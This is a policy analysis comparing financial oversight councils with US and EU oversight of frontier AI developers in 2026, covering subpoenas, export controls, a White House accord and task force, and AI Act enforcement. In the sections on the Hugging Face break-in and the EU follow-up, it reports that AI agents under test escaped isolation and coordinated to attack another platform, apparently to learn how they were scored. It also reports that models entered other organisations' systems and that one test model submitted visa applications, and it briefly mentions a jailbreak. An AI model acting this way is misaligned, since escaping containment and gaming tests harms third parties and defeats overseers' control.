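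The law lets both the OFR and FSOC demand data before anyone has shown that a danger exists. To issue a subpoena, the OFR's director only has to find that the office needs the data for its work, and FSOC can require reports to learn whether something is a threat. The pressure to show a danger first comes from politics. When Senator Jack Reed wanted the OFR to subpoena data on trades that banks use to pass the risk of their loans to outside investors, he felt the need to add that he was not "authorizing fishing expeditions".

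Family offices, which invest the money of wealthy families, are another example. One of them, Archegos, had borrowed about $30 billion when it collapsed in 2021, and an FSOC working group found that its failure put material stress on large financial institutions. In December 2022 Rohit Chopra, then head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, recommended that FSOC and the OFR close the gap in data on family offices. Scott then asked Borzekowski to agree that the OFR should take on projects only with overwhelming support among FSOC's members. Under that rule, a member who suspected a danger would have to persuade most of the others before any of them had seen the data.

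Waiting for proof of danger before demanding data is a poor rule when the data costs little to collect. Suppose officials see a 5 percent chance that an opaque market is dangerous, that collecting the data would cost $1 million, and that finding the danger in time would prevent a loss of $100 million. The expected benefit is $5 million, so the demand is worth making, as it would be at any probability above 1 percent. This assumes that the data would reveal the danger and that officials would then act. If they would act only one time in five, the expected benefit falls to $1 million and the demand only breaks even. A council that rarely acts therefore has less reason to demand data, and firms have a better argument for refusing. An agency that had to show that an AI model was dangerous before testing it would likewise have to forgo some worthwhile tests.

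Voluntary pilots are one way to get some evidence without a legal fight. The repo rule relied on them, but they work only when firms agree to take part.

### Can an unused subpoena still work?

Councils could be issuing few subpoenas because the threat of one is enough to make firms cooperate. Berner called the subpoena "a great tool to have in the toolkit" because it "enhances our power to persuade". A firm that expects to lose in court may prefer to cooperate early, when it can still help to decide what it reports and in what form.

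The argument holds only if firms believe the threat. Suppose handing over data costs a firm 1 and a subpoena would cost it 10, including legal fees and the data it would have to produce anyway. The firm will cooperate out of self-interest only if it thinks the chance of a subpoena is above 10 percent. After more than a decade without one, its lawyers might reasonably put the chance much lower.

The repo pilots are weak evidence for Berner's view. The firms that volunteered were large dealers, and those in the first pilot belonged to bank holding companies that the Federal Reserve already supervised. The Federal Reserve also helped to run that pilot, so these firms may have taken part to stay on good terms with their supervisor. Neither pilot tested whether a hedge fund or a stablecoin issuer would have cooperated. The Congressional Oversight Panel's experience with AIG fits Berner's view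 a little better, because the panel had no subpoena power and some of AIG's trading partners withheld information. But that is a single case, and those firms had unusual reasons to avoid attention.

A record of the OFR's requests would be much better evidence, because it would show how many firms refused at first and how many of those agreed after the OFR mentioned a subpoena. Researchers could also compare how often firms agree to similar requests from agencies with and without subpoena power. If firms refused the OFR and nothing happened to them, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Warren and Reed requested part of this record in 2023, including which crypto companies the OFR had asked for data and which had supplied it.

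Even willing firms may supply data that mislead. The voluntary data from the 2022 pilot made the repo market it covered look more dangerous than it was. In the pilot, borrowers in 70 percent of the repo outstanding had put up no extra collateral to protect the lender. A later OFR analysis found that about half of these transactions were between companies in the same group, which the pilot could not fully take into account. Leaving them out reduced the figure to 42 percent, according to Finadium's *OFR data analysis of non-cleared bilateral repo finds 42% of client repo*.

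## How do US agencies share the oversight of frontier AI developers?

No US agency has general authority over frontier AI developers. Several agencies have powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as controlling exports or punishing fraud, and can use some of them against an AI company. But federal officials generally need a developer's consent to test a model before its release. During 2026 the White House added a confidential review process, a voluntary accord and a task force of agency heads, none of which had legal force. The Commerce Department, by contrast, used an export law to take two models off the market within a day.

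### Who can compel what

| Body | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models | Nothing | It tests a model only if the developer agrees |
| Commerce's export-control bureau | A license before a company exports a model or gives foreign nationals access to it | The law covers exports, not safety in general |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An end to unfair or deceptive practices, and written answers to its questions | It can't require approval before a release |
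| Justice Department | Evidence by subpoena, and penalties through the courts | Someone must have broken a law |
| Defense Department | Terms for its own contracts, and the exclusion of suppliers it considers a security risk | It can't regulate what a company sells to the public |
| Treasury and FSOC | Data from financial companies | AI developers are not financial companies |
| California and New York | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | The federal government opposes many state AI laws |

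The FTC has the broadest power in this group to demand information. It can order companies to answer written questions without first suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. It could also ask developers how they isolate dangerous models during tests, but it would get written answers rather than access to the models.

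In January 2025, the government gave up another way to get information from AI developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require developers to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before any court had ruled on whether the law authorized this requirement.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has little power over AI developers, because its designation power and the subpoenas of the Office of Financial Research (OFR) apply only to financial companies. FSOC's 2023 annual report named AI as a potential vulnerability in the financial system, and in December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an FSOC working group on AI. FSOC couldn't make a developer explain a flaw in its model, but it could use the OFR to make banks report which models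 they depend on. Those reports would help show whether a flaw in one model could affect many banks at once.

### The June order and its secret framework

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which assigned a group led by the National Security Agency to design a review process for new models. Under this process, developers would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order also created a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could work together on software vulnerabilities.

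Trump's order describes both arrangements as voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal publication, pointed out that mandatory approval would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Commerce Department manages the reviews and had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

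### How Commerce forced two models offline

On June 12, while the framework was still being drafted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that placed its two most advanced models under export controls. One was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had shared only with selected partners because it was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The other was Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that was available to the public.

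The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, in theory including those who work at Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off access for everyone, including Americans.

Commerce had reportedly acted because researchers at Amazon had discovered a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 give information about security flaws in websites. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* described the jailbreak as narrow and cited Katie Moussouris, the head of a cybersecurity firm, who said such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. Commerce gave no public explanation. Anthropic still had not learned the reason when the controls ended, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

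Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls entirely. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1, after 19 days. In return, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called the episode the first major use of export law against AI models themselves rather than chips or other hardware.

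Officials treated OpenAI differently from Anthropic, making a request rather than issuing an order. On the day that Commerce partly relented toward Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of customers vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". The restricted release lasted about two weeks.

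As director of the OFR, Richard Berner argued that the power to issue subpoenas can persuade companies even if the agency never uses it. GPT-5.6 is better evidence for that idea than anything in the OFR's own history. OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's best models, so it had reason to take a request seriously. De Mooy thinks developers were probably calculating that resisting would hurt them more than complying. OpenAI said it cooperated because this offered the best path to wider access, which is much the same calculation.

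The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the supposedly voluntary program had become an involuntary licensing regime. That is a fair description of how companies experienced it in June. Under a legal licensing regime, though, a company would have an application to file, criteria to meet and a way to appeal a refusal, and OpenAI had none of these.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

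In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

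METR has no legal power to demand records or testimony, so its investigation depended on what OpenAI let it see. METR's damaging findings show that voluntary access can be useful, but a company that expects such findings could refuse the next request.

The federal powers in the table were poorly suited to the incident. OpenAI had not exported anything or released a product. Breaking into a computer is a federal crime, but the statute punishes people who do so intentionally, and apparently nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The FTC could have demanded written answers, but it has not said whether it did, and its investigations are usually confidential.

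Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organization, said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate serious cases and more visibility into how companies use models internally. Visibility into internal use matters because the June framework concerns access before a release, and these agents caused harm during a test.

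### The September accord

On September 29, Trump signed an accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The accord has four parts, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and to keep them from hacking into other systems.
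2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the findings and oversees the controls.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, although its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

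Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Officials could learn the result only if the company chose to tell them, so the accord adds little to what the government knows. It may still improve safety inside the six companies, because a director who has read a bad report will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

### A task force with 120 days

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. He ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former SEC chairman, chairs the force. Its vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defense undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence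 Force"* (2026). Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent are also members. David Sacks, Clayton's predecessor as the administration's AI "czar", and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

Under its charter, the force will plan responses to AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture" and recommend ways to respond better "under existing authorities", according to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the force will also examine whether the law should make AI companies report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. That would be a new power to compel reporting, but the force can only recommend it.

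The members adopted the charter at their first official meeting on October 15. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this started a 120-day period ending on February 12, 2027.

- The president's science advisers will write a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".
- Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the accord.
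- Michael is building a system through which developers will warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- A committee that includes the Justice Department and the FTC will coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection.
- Kupor is consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force's members did not discuss new laws or rules. But its four leaders warned developers that week that they would not tolerate late incident reports, weak fixes or attempts to dodge responsibility. No federal rule yet defines when an incident report is late, which weakens the warning. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

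The force's leaders then met the accord's six signatories on December 3 and agreed on deadlines, which the accord itself had not set. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

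The force has weaker formal powers than FSOC. It has no statutory basis, no power to designate a company and no research office with subpoena power. But if Trump wants an agency to use a power, nobody on the force is likely to refuse, because most members work directly for the president. FSOC's voting members include the heads of commissions that Congress designed to be independent. About two months after the accord, the force also obtained delivery dates from the companies, which is quick by the standards of financial councils, though the companies can largely decide what they deliver on those dates.

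### The Justice Department and the states

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo dated October 13, two days before the White House group's first meeting, and announced it on November 5. According to the National Law Review, the task force's six functions are to organize the department's AI cases, keep its offices from working at cross-purposes, recommend priorities, serve as the contact for the White House group, coordinate civil lawsuits, and write guidance on prosecutions and compliance. Its members include representatives of the FBI and the National Security Division.

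When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. Notification could stop two offices from pursuing the same company on conflicting theories. Prosecutors don't appear to need the task force's approval, but the National Law Review expects notification to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

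The task force also took over the work of an older unit with a very different purpose. In December 2025 Trump had signed an order against state AI laws he considered too burdensome. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) describes the tasks the order gave several agencies. Justice was to challenge these laws in court, and Attorney General Pam Bondi created a litigation unit for this on January 9. Commerce was to list the laws and put conditions on about $21 billion of broadband funding for the states. The FTC was to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on what models may output. Two of these tasks were due by March 11.

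Unlike the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's campaign against state laws gave each agency a defined job, a legal theory and in some cases a date. The administration has not yet done the same for the safety of frontier models. Even with these assignments, the campaign started slowly, and the litigation unit had filed no lawsuits when Mondaq's article appeared.

The laws potentially at risk include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, the two that come closest to regulating frontier developers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

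On November 16, California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and its employees to testify under oath, so this case may reveal more than METR could. But it will probably take years, and the court will judge what OpenAI did in July rather than what it should do with its next model.

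### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept these restrictions.

In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to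 rehear the case.

Other parts of the government treated the same company as a partner. Commerce ended its export controls after Anthropic promised to keep finding and fixing problems in its models, which requires Anthropic to have influence over those models. Lutnick then said approving Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Four days after the appeals court's decision, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic's chief executive that calls for the company to control its models more tightly.

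Some of this difference is reasonable, since a buyer can turn down a supplier whose terms it dislikes even if a regulator considers the product safe for everyone else. It becomes a problem when agencies want opposite things from the developer. Michael's role adds a practical difficulty. Anthropic would report its security failures through a system built by a senior official of the department it is fighting in court, and its lawyers will presumably want to know who else at the Pentagon can read the reports.

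### How well the three explanations fit

Reluctance to act explains only part of this record. In June, Commerce acted without waiting for more data, in response to a jailbreak that at least one expert thought minor. Federal officials have been much slower to make rules. After the July break-in, they relied on voluntary commitments and a task force that will report in February.

That slowness may reflect policy rather than inaction bias. Trump openly opposes new regulation and gives his reasons, so his officials are carrying out a policy that voters can judge. But the force is also divided in a way that makes councils hesitate. Curi reported that Bessent and Wiles had privately encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worried that it would slow development or reduce competition. A body that must reconcile these camps may find it easier to agree on another study than on a rule.

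Weak powers explain more of the inaction. The force can convene agencies and make recommendations, which puts it near the bottom of the ladder of council powers. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the published material that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord. The force's member agencies have real powers, but none lets an official order a developer to improve its safeguards during a test. The July incident therefore meets the first of the four conditions for calling inaction a failure, because officials had evidence of a serious risk, but probably not the second, because they lacked a suitable tool. Congress is partly responsible for that gap, as is the president, who has discouraged it from legislating.

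The force has less excuse for leaving information powers unused. Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, heads the FTC, the agency with the broadest power to question developers. Without a new law, the FTC could order the six signatories to answer questions about every serious containment failure in the past year. The force chose instead to design a reporting system that so far depends on cooperation. Answers to an FTC order would help officials decide whether reporting should be mandatory, because they would show how many incidents companies had kept to themselves.

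### When one agency can act alone

The export-control episode was a different kind of failure, uncoordinated action, in which an agency uses its own power to address a shared risk before the other responsible agencies have compared evidence or agreed on a goal. Financial councils rarely have this problem because a designation needs so many votes, whereas Commerce could act with only Lutnick's signature.

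The sequence of events suggests that agreement came late, though outsiders can't be sure whom Lutnick consulted. Trump had just assigned the review of new models to a group led by another agency. Lutnick said afterward that his department had spent two weeks analyzing Fable 5 "to ensure alignment across the US Government", work that would normally come before a shutdown. Commerce dropped the restriction on foreign users after 18 days in exchange for promises that it could have sought before imposing it.

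*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, explains why this can go wrong even when everyone means well. If any one of several actors can take a step alone, the one who most overestimates its value is likely to take it. For example, three agencies might assess a model independently, each with a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless model for a dangerous one and a 60 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous one.

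| Agencies that must agree to block a model | Chance of blocking a harmless model | Chance of blocking a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27% | 94% |
| Any two | 3% | 65% |
| All three | 0.1% | 22% |

The numbers are invented, and real agencies would share evidence, which would bring the rows closer together. Still, they show why neither extreme is attractive. FSOC is near the bottom of the table, where members seldom do harm but often miss dangers. In June the government was near the top. If dangerous models are rare, most of the models it blocks in that position will be harmless. Those false alarms may still be worth accepting if one missed model could cause a catastrophe, especially when an agency can reverse a block within weeks.

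The best defense of what Commerce did is that it needed to act quickly. FSOC spent 17 months on the in-depth stage of its MetLife review, and the government could not wait that long to respond to a jailbreak that let thousands of people attack computer systems. But a quick order can still come with a stated reason, a narrower scope and a fixed date for other agencies to review it. Commerce did not publicly offer Anthropic any of these.

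In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the order part of an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suspected that officials were less afraid of Fable 5 than angry at Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute. If so, the agencies coordinated too closely. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that anger wasn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government. The dispute could still have made officials act faster and more harshly against Anthropic. Commerce could settle the question by publishing its reasons.

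### The case for restraint

Administration officials make several arguments against a stronger federal regulator. Trump's main argument is competition with China. Clayton frames this competition as a safety issue, saying that "the risk of not being first is high" because a country that falls behind will be less able to deal with its adversaries' AI. Kupor argues that a rulebook based on today's knowledge would soon be obsolete and have unintended consequences. Trump also thinks the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" can punish wrongdoing, MeriTalk reported. Bessent, who has called some warnings about AI alarmist, says that people at the labs "have to accept responsibility", according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

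Kupor and others add that outside audits and direct reports to corporate boards can rival traditional oversight because of their consequences under securities law. This is the most interesting of the arguments because it involves a penalty. A company that boasts of its controls while its auditor reports that they don't work could face investor lawsuits and SEC action. But securities law protects investors from being misled, so a company that honestly disclosed weak controls would comply, and people harmed by its models may own no shares.

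Critics in Congress doubt that the task force can replace enforceable rules. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said that nobody knew what authority he would have or whether he would review the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan said the effort lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, is more sympathetic to self-regulation and expects the companies to form an industry body. But he warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge their own compliance.

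The events of June also undercut the claim that the government is leaving the industry alone. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which the government intervenes in individual companies without clear rules. A developer under such a policy faces many of the burdens of regulation, including delay and lost customers, and can't plan for them. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned that restricting releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. If RANE is right, the administration's argument about competition is a reason to prefer predictable rules to improvised ones.

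Kupor's worry about obsolete rules is more convincing, because models change faster than Congress legislates. De Mooy draws a partial answer from export control. For decades the government has published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, so companies know when they need a license, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes a public threshold for AI, based on abilities such as automated hacking, that officials would update as models improve. Companies would then know in advance which models the government intends to review. The threshold would be hard to choose because AI has no measure as simple as key length, but officials already have to make that judgment in private each time they decide which model to examine.

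## Do the European Union and the United Kingdom avoid these failures?

The European Union has given one institution, the European Commission, the powers to question frontier AI developers, test their models and take those models off the market. This avoids the main weaknesses of a council. The Commission first used these powers within weeks of receiving them, but by early December 2026 it had used them only to ask questions. The United Kingdom has no comparable enforcer and relies on voluntary testing and on regulators with other responsibilities.

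### Who does what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with what the law calls systemic risks. These are risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Four kinds of body share the work.

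| Body | Who belongs to it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models |
| AI Board | Representatives of the member states | Advises, and must be consulted before the AI Office evaluates a model |
| Scientific panel | Independent experts | Alerts the AI Office to systemic risks and can ask the Commission to request information |
| National authorities | Regulators in each member state | Supervise most other AI systems |

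The AI Office has to consult the AI Board, which resembles a council, before it evaluates a model, but it doesn't need the board's agreement.

The division between the AI Office and national authorities is less tidy. Mondaq explains that the AI Office supervises a developer's models and the products the developer builds on them. If a German software company builds a product on an American model, the AI Office generally supervises the model and a German authority supervises the product. The two regulators will have to work together when nobody knows whether a flaw is in the model or the product. But it is clear who supervises the developer, which is not the case in the United States.

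### From a question to a fine

The AI Act gives officials increasingly forceful enforcement powers in four articles: Article 91 on information, Article 92 on evaluations, Article 93 on corrective measures and Article 101 on fines.

1. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. This is optional, and it can come before any of the next three steps.
2. The Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline.
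3. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can demand access for this purpose and appoint independent experts.
4. The Commission can tell the provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
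5. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request, refuses access or fails to carry out a measure. It must first give the provider a chance to respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The power to evaluate goes further than a subpoena. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lets officials demand access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and to the computers that run it. They can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what they tested. In the United States, officials generally need the developer's consent to such an evaluation.

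The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", which could slow it down. A lack of evaluators would therefore also limit its ability to demand safer models. The Act does not attach this condition to withdrawing or recalling a model, although a recall is much more drastic than a demand to reduce risk.

If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. This would let the Commission move about as fast as the US Commerce Department did in June, but it would need an initial finding that the provider had broken the AI Act, whereas Commerce gave no public reason for its order.

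The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Suppose that fixing a weakness would delay a release and cost this company €100 million. The threat of the maximum fine would justify the fix only if the company thought it had more than a one-in-six chance of paying it. No provider has yet paid a fine under these rules, so companies have little evidence for estimating that chance. A recall could cost far more than the fine, because the company would lose its European sales of the model.

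### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2. The regulation on evaluations and fines entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The first requests for information followed later that month.

Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, which is too late. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said the Commission used its new powers for the first time that week. Her statement fits the date given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which is Monday, August 24.

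The requests covered safety and copyright. On safety, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. On copyright, it wrote to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

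Reports differ on how many companies received each set. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv and Mondaq give roughly the same number for the copyright requests alone. But in October Virkkunen said that about 10 companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures suggest that about 30 was the total for both sets. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests.

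Companies had to answer the letters. The confusion on this point probably comes from the letters' title, which Mätzler gives as "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the law distinguishes a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, from a formal decision. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a company that didn't answer another request before imposing a fine.

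### What the Commission did next

On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for AI providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

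The incidents were the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and three cases in which Anthropic's Claude got into other organizations' systems during tests. The August questions were about safety practices in general. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that on Friday, November 6, the Commission had asked specifically about the incidents. (Bloomberg's unnamed sources say it did so in October.) The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any took place in Europe.

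Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, developers won't report the incidents they never notice, and a stronger power to demand documents won't reveal them either. To find them, officials would need to examine how a company monitors its agents, or run their own tests.

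The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

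### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The companies may have a legal defense, because the AI Act contains exemptions for research and the agents escaped while the developers were testing them. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act applies to such cases. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach.

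The argument for applying the AI Act rests on Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from developing them, as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this view, the research exemption does not excuse a provider that already has duties under Article 55.

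This reading makes more sense for safety, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers does the same damage whether or not its model is on sale. But a court has to apply the exemption as legislators wrote it, and its ruling may depend on whether the model was already available in the EU. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to comment on which versions were available there. If the companies win this argument, the EU will have strong enforcement powers that it can use only after some of the most dangerous work is over.

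### Can a few dozen people check the answers?

A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office had 145 staff. Its AI safety team had 38 people and its regulation and compliance team had 34. Other counts of safety or evaluation staff are similar. Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) put the evaluation unit at 36, and Agence Europe (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*) put the safety staff at 40.

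The team has 38 people for about 10 companies on the safety list, fewer than four per company, and it has other work. FSOC's office is about the same size, but FSOC can borrow staff from member agencies and mostly reads their data, while the AI Office has to judge models that Virkkunen says are getting harder to evaluate. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

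The AI Office can partly offset the shortage by hiring independent experts, but few people have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them work with developers. Under the procedural regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. This protects against conflicts of interest but reduces the number of people who can do the evaluation.

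Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. The August safety requests went to about 10 companies, roughly in line with this advice.

### Why one enforcer may act sooner than a council

The Commission sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, while the OFR took more than four years to collect its first data directly from companies. This comparison makes the Commission look better than it should, because its staff had been in talks with AI developers for a year before August and the summer's incidents made questions easy to justify. But there are also structural reasons to expect a single enforcer to move faster.

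The AI Office doesn't need to assemble a majority. In the earlier voting example, a good measure had a 51 percent chance of approval under FSOC's rule, while a single enforcer with the same judgment as each member would approve it 70 percent of the time. A single enforcer would also act wrongly more often than a council that requires broad agreement, which is one reason for the advisory bodies. The scientific panel can point out a danger that the AI Office has missed, and the AI Board can object to a poor evaluation, but neither has a veto.

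A council member also shares the blame for inaction with the other agencies, but when an AI model causes harm in Europe, the Commission can't easily claim that another regulator was in charge.

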